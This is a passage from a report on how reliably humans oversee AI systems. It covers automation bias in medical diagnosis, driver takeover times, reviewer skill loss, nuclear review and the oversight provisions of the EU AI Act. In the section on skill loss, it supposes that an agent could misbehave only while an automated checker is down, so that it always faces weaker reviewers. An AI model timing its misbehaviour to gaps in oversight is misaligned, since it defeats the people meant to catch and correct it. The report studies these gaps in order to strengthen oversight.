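The cadets also took the adviser's testing record into account. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had a long record of testing and in 4.6% when it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished the two. It mattered little to the cadets whether the adviser was a machine or a person. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference between the groups, but they can't show it, because the surveys were three years apart and the cadets were already better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The design also could not test errors of omission, where the aid stays silent and nobody acts.

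### When the AI gets worse without warning

An overseer may also have to notice that a system has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, some of them final-year students. The physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that had supposedly scored 96% in validation. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten cases to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

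The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% in the last block, where every recommendation was wrong. Afterward, 12.5% mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes. The last block also paired each sound with the wrong picture, which should have made the fault easier to notice but may also have confused people.

Half the physicians had to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. This did not help, although many designers recommend it. In the last block, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided judgments had not worsened over the session. They reached reasonable conclusions and then abandoned them, so their errors were in decision-making rather than detection.

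*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found the same pattern in a task where people chose moves with an AI's help. When the researchers lowered the quality of the advice, the share of good final choices dropped from 70% to 21%, while people's first choices stayed about as good as before. After five more trials, the share had recovered only to 33%.

Smaller declines in reliability are harder to spot, especially in a good system. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyzed an experiment with 60 people whose aid started out 75% or 90% reliable and then lost up to 10 percentage points. People needed a larger loss before they reported a failure if the aid had started at 90%. Statistically, the same loss should be easier to detect in the better aid. Over 100 trials, a fall from 90% to 85% raises the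 expected number of errors from 10 to 15, an increase of 1.7 standard deviations, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it from 25 to 30, an increase of 1.2 standard deviations.

Overseers also err by trusting the AI too little. The physicians' 81% in the first block was below the AI's own 90%. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people used a diagnostic aid, and their results fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable, because they did not rely on it enough.

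### Taking over in time

Time often limits how reliably drivers can oversee automated driving. A review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reports an analysis of 520 takeovers in which drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take control. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on factors such as the driver's age, the urgency of the takeover and what else the driver was doing.

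HRA's time curves apply here almost unchanged. The next table uses EPRI's lognormal formula with a typical response time of 2.72 seconds and, for illustration, the σ of 0.57 that EPRI measured in control room crews.

| Warning before the car gets into trouble | Probability that the driver is too late |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 5% |
| 3 seconds | 43% |
| 0.5 seconds | Over 99% |

The last row is realistic. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even a well-trained, alert driver could not reliably take over in that time.

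When automation fails silently, there is no warning to time. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which an automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, with a warning in half the runs. The 50 participants analyzed rated their trust in the system at an average of 4.7 out of 7 with warnings and 3.9 without. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated car fell from 74% before the experiment to 28% after it.

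The paper proposes trust as a performance shaping factor (PSF), but it does not yet report how often drivers failed to take over or crashed. Drivers rated their trust after each run, so a failure may have affected the rating rather than the reverse. An analyst can't use these ratings to get a multiplier for the probability of failure.

### What HRA covers and what it lacks

Several of the usual PSFs carry over to overseers:

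- **Time available** works as it does for a control room crew. It matters in slow work too: programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though part of the extra time went into the repair.
- **Displays** matter because a visible failure prompts people to look, as the coding experiment showed.
- **Training** helps somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made non-experts less likely to pick up an AI's bias. According to Stein, pilots benefit more from practice with deliberate failures than from hearing that failures are possible, but neither removes the problem.
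- **Workload** depends on how much output people have to check, which accuracy does not determine. Wang and colleagues cite two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's output and 30% of the other's.

HRA has less to offer on trust, whose effect changes direction with the quality of the AI. It also has no good way to handle errors that the reviewer is unable to recognize. Experts in the *EduPanel* test caught 55% of ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two, and programmers fixed between 8% and 75% of hidden defects, depending on the task. IDHEAS-ECA accounts for complexity, but more time and a clearer display won't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognize a mistake, so the analyst should set the miss rate for that kind of error close to 1.

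Most human reliability analysis methods also leave out skill loss, because they describe a crew at one moment. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that decides how much practice to give its reviewers when an automated checker does much of the work. In this model, a better checker makes practice less worthwhile.

| | Errors detected while the checker works | Errors detected when it first fails |
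|---|---|---|
| Least informative checker | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative checker | 99.3% | 21.5% |

Even if the better checker is down 5% of the time, in short outages, the organization misses only 4.6% of errors on average, compared with 13.8% with the worse one. But 85% of the errors missed with the better checker occur during its outages. The 4.6% average also assumes that errors arrive at random times, and an agent that misbehaved only during outages would always face the weaker reviewers.

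These figures come from a model. The closest real observation is from colonoscopy. After AI assistance came into routine use, doctors working without it found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. Gan and Gan point out that this was an observational study, so changes in patients or effort could explain part of the drop.

### Reviewing safety documents

Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organization, applies this evidence to the people who review safety analyses for a nuclear regulator. Most research on automation bias concerns decisions that take seconds or minutes, while a licensing review can take years. Reviewers have time to think, their colleagues check their work, and they must justify their conclusions in writing.

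Stein argues that slow work has its own risks. Over months, reviewers get used to a tool that is usually right and treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. They lose practice at reading long submissions themselves, and each may assume that someone else has checked. One experiment that Stein cites found teams no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had not flagged. The paper has no measurements from nuclear review, where large-scale use of AI is still limited, so the strength of these effects in that setting is unknown.

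For findings that bear directly on safety, Stein wants a qualified reviewer to form a first assessment before seeing the AI's output. The heart-sound experiment gives some reason to doubt this procedure, because it did not protect the physicians. Their first judgments held up, but revising them made them worse. It might work better to keep the first assessment on record and send any disagreement with the AI to another person.

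Stein also recommends blind tests with deliberately inserted errors, which would let a risk analyst estimate how often reviewers miss errors. Review logs can't provide this rate because they record only the errors that reviewers caught, the opposite gap from a plant's incident reports. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50 inserted errors, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 34%. Repeating the test every year would show whether the rate is rising.

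### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article sets a miss rate, so the requirement depends largely on what "effectively" means. Gan and Gan add that the Act does not specify how overseers keep their competence once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that competence for periods when an automated component is unavailable. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which would make the miss rate central. They also warn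 that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. In their study, physicians using the AI did no better than the AI alone when it was reliable, and did worse than physicians without it when it was unreliable.

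American nuclear regulations require licensed reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Those who fall short of this must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators must also pass an operating test every year. A comparable rule for people who oversee AI could require them to catch a stated share of planted errors, including some while the automated checks are switched off.
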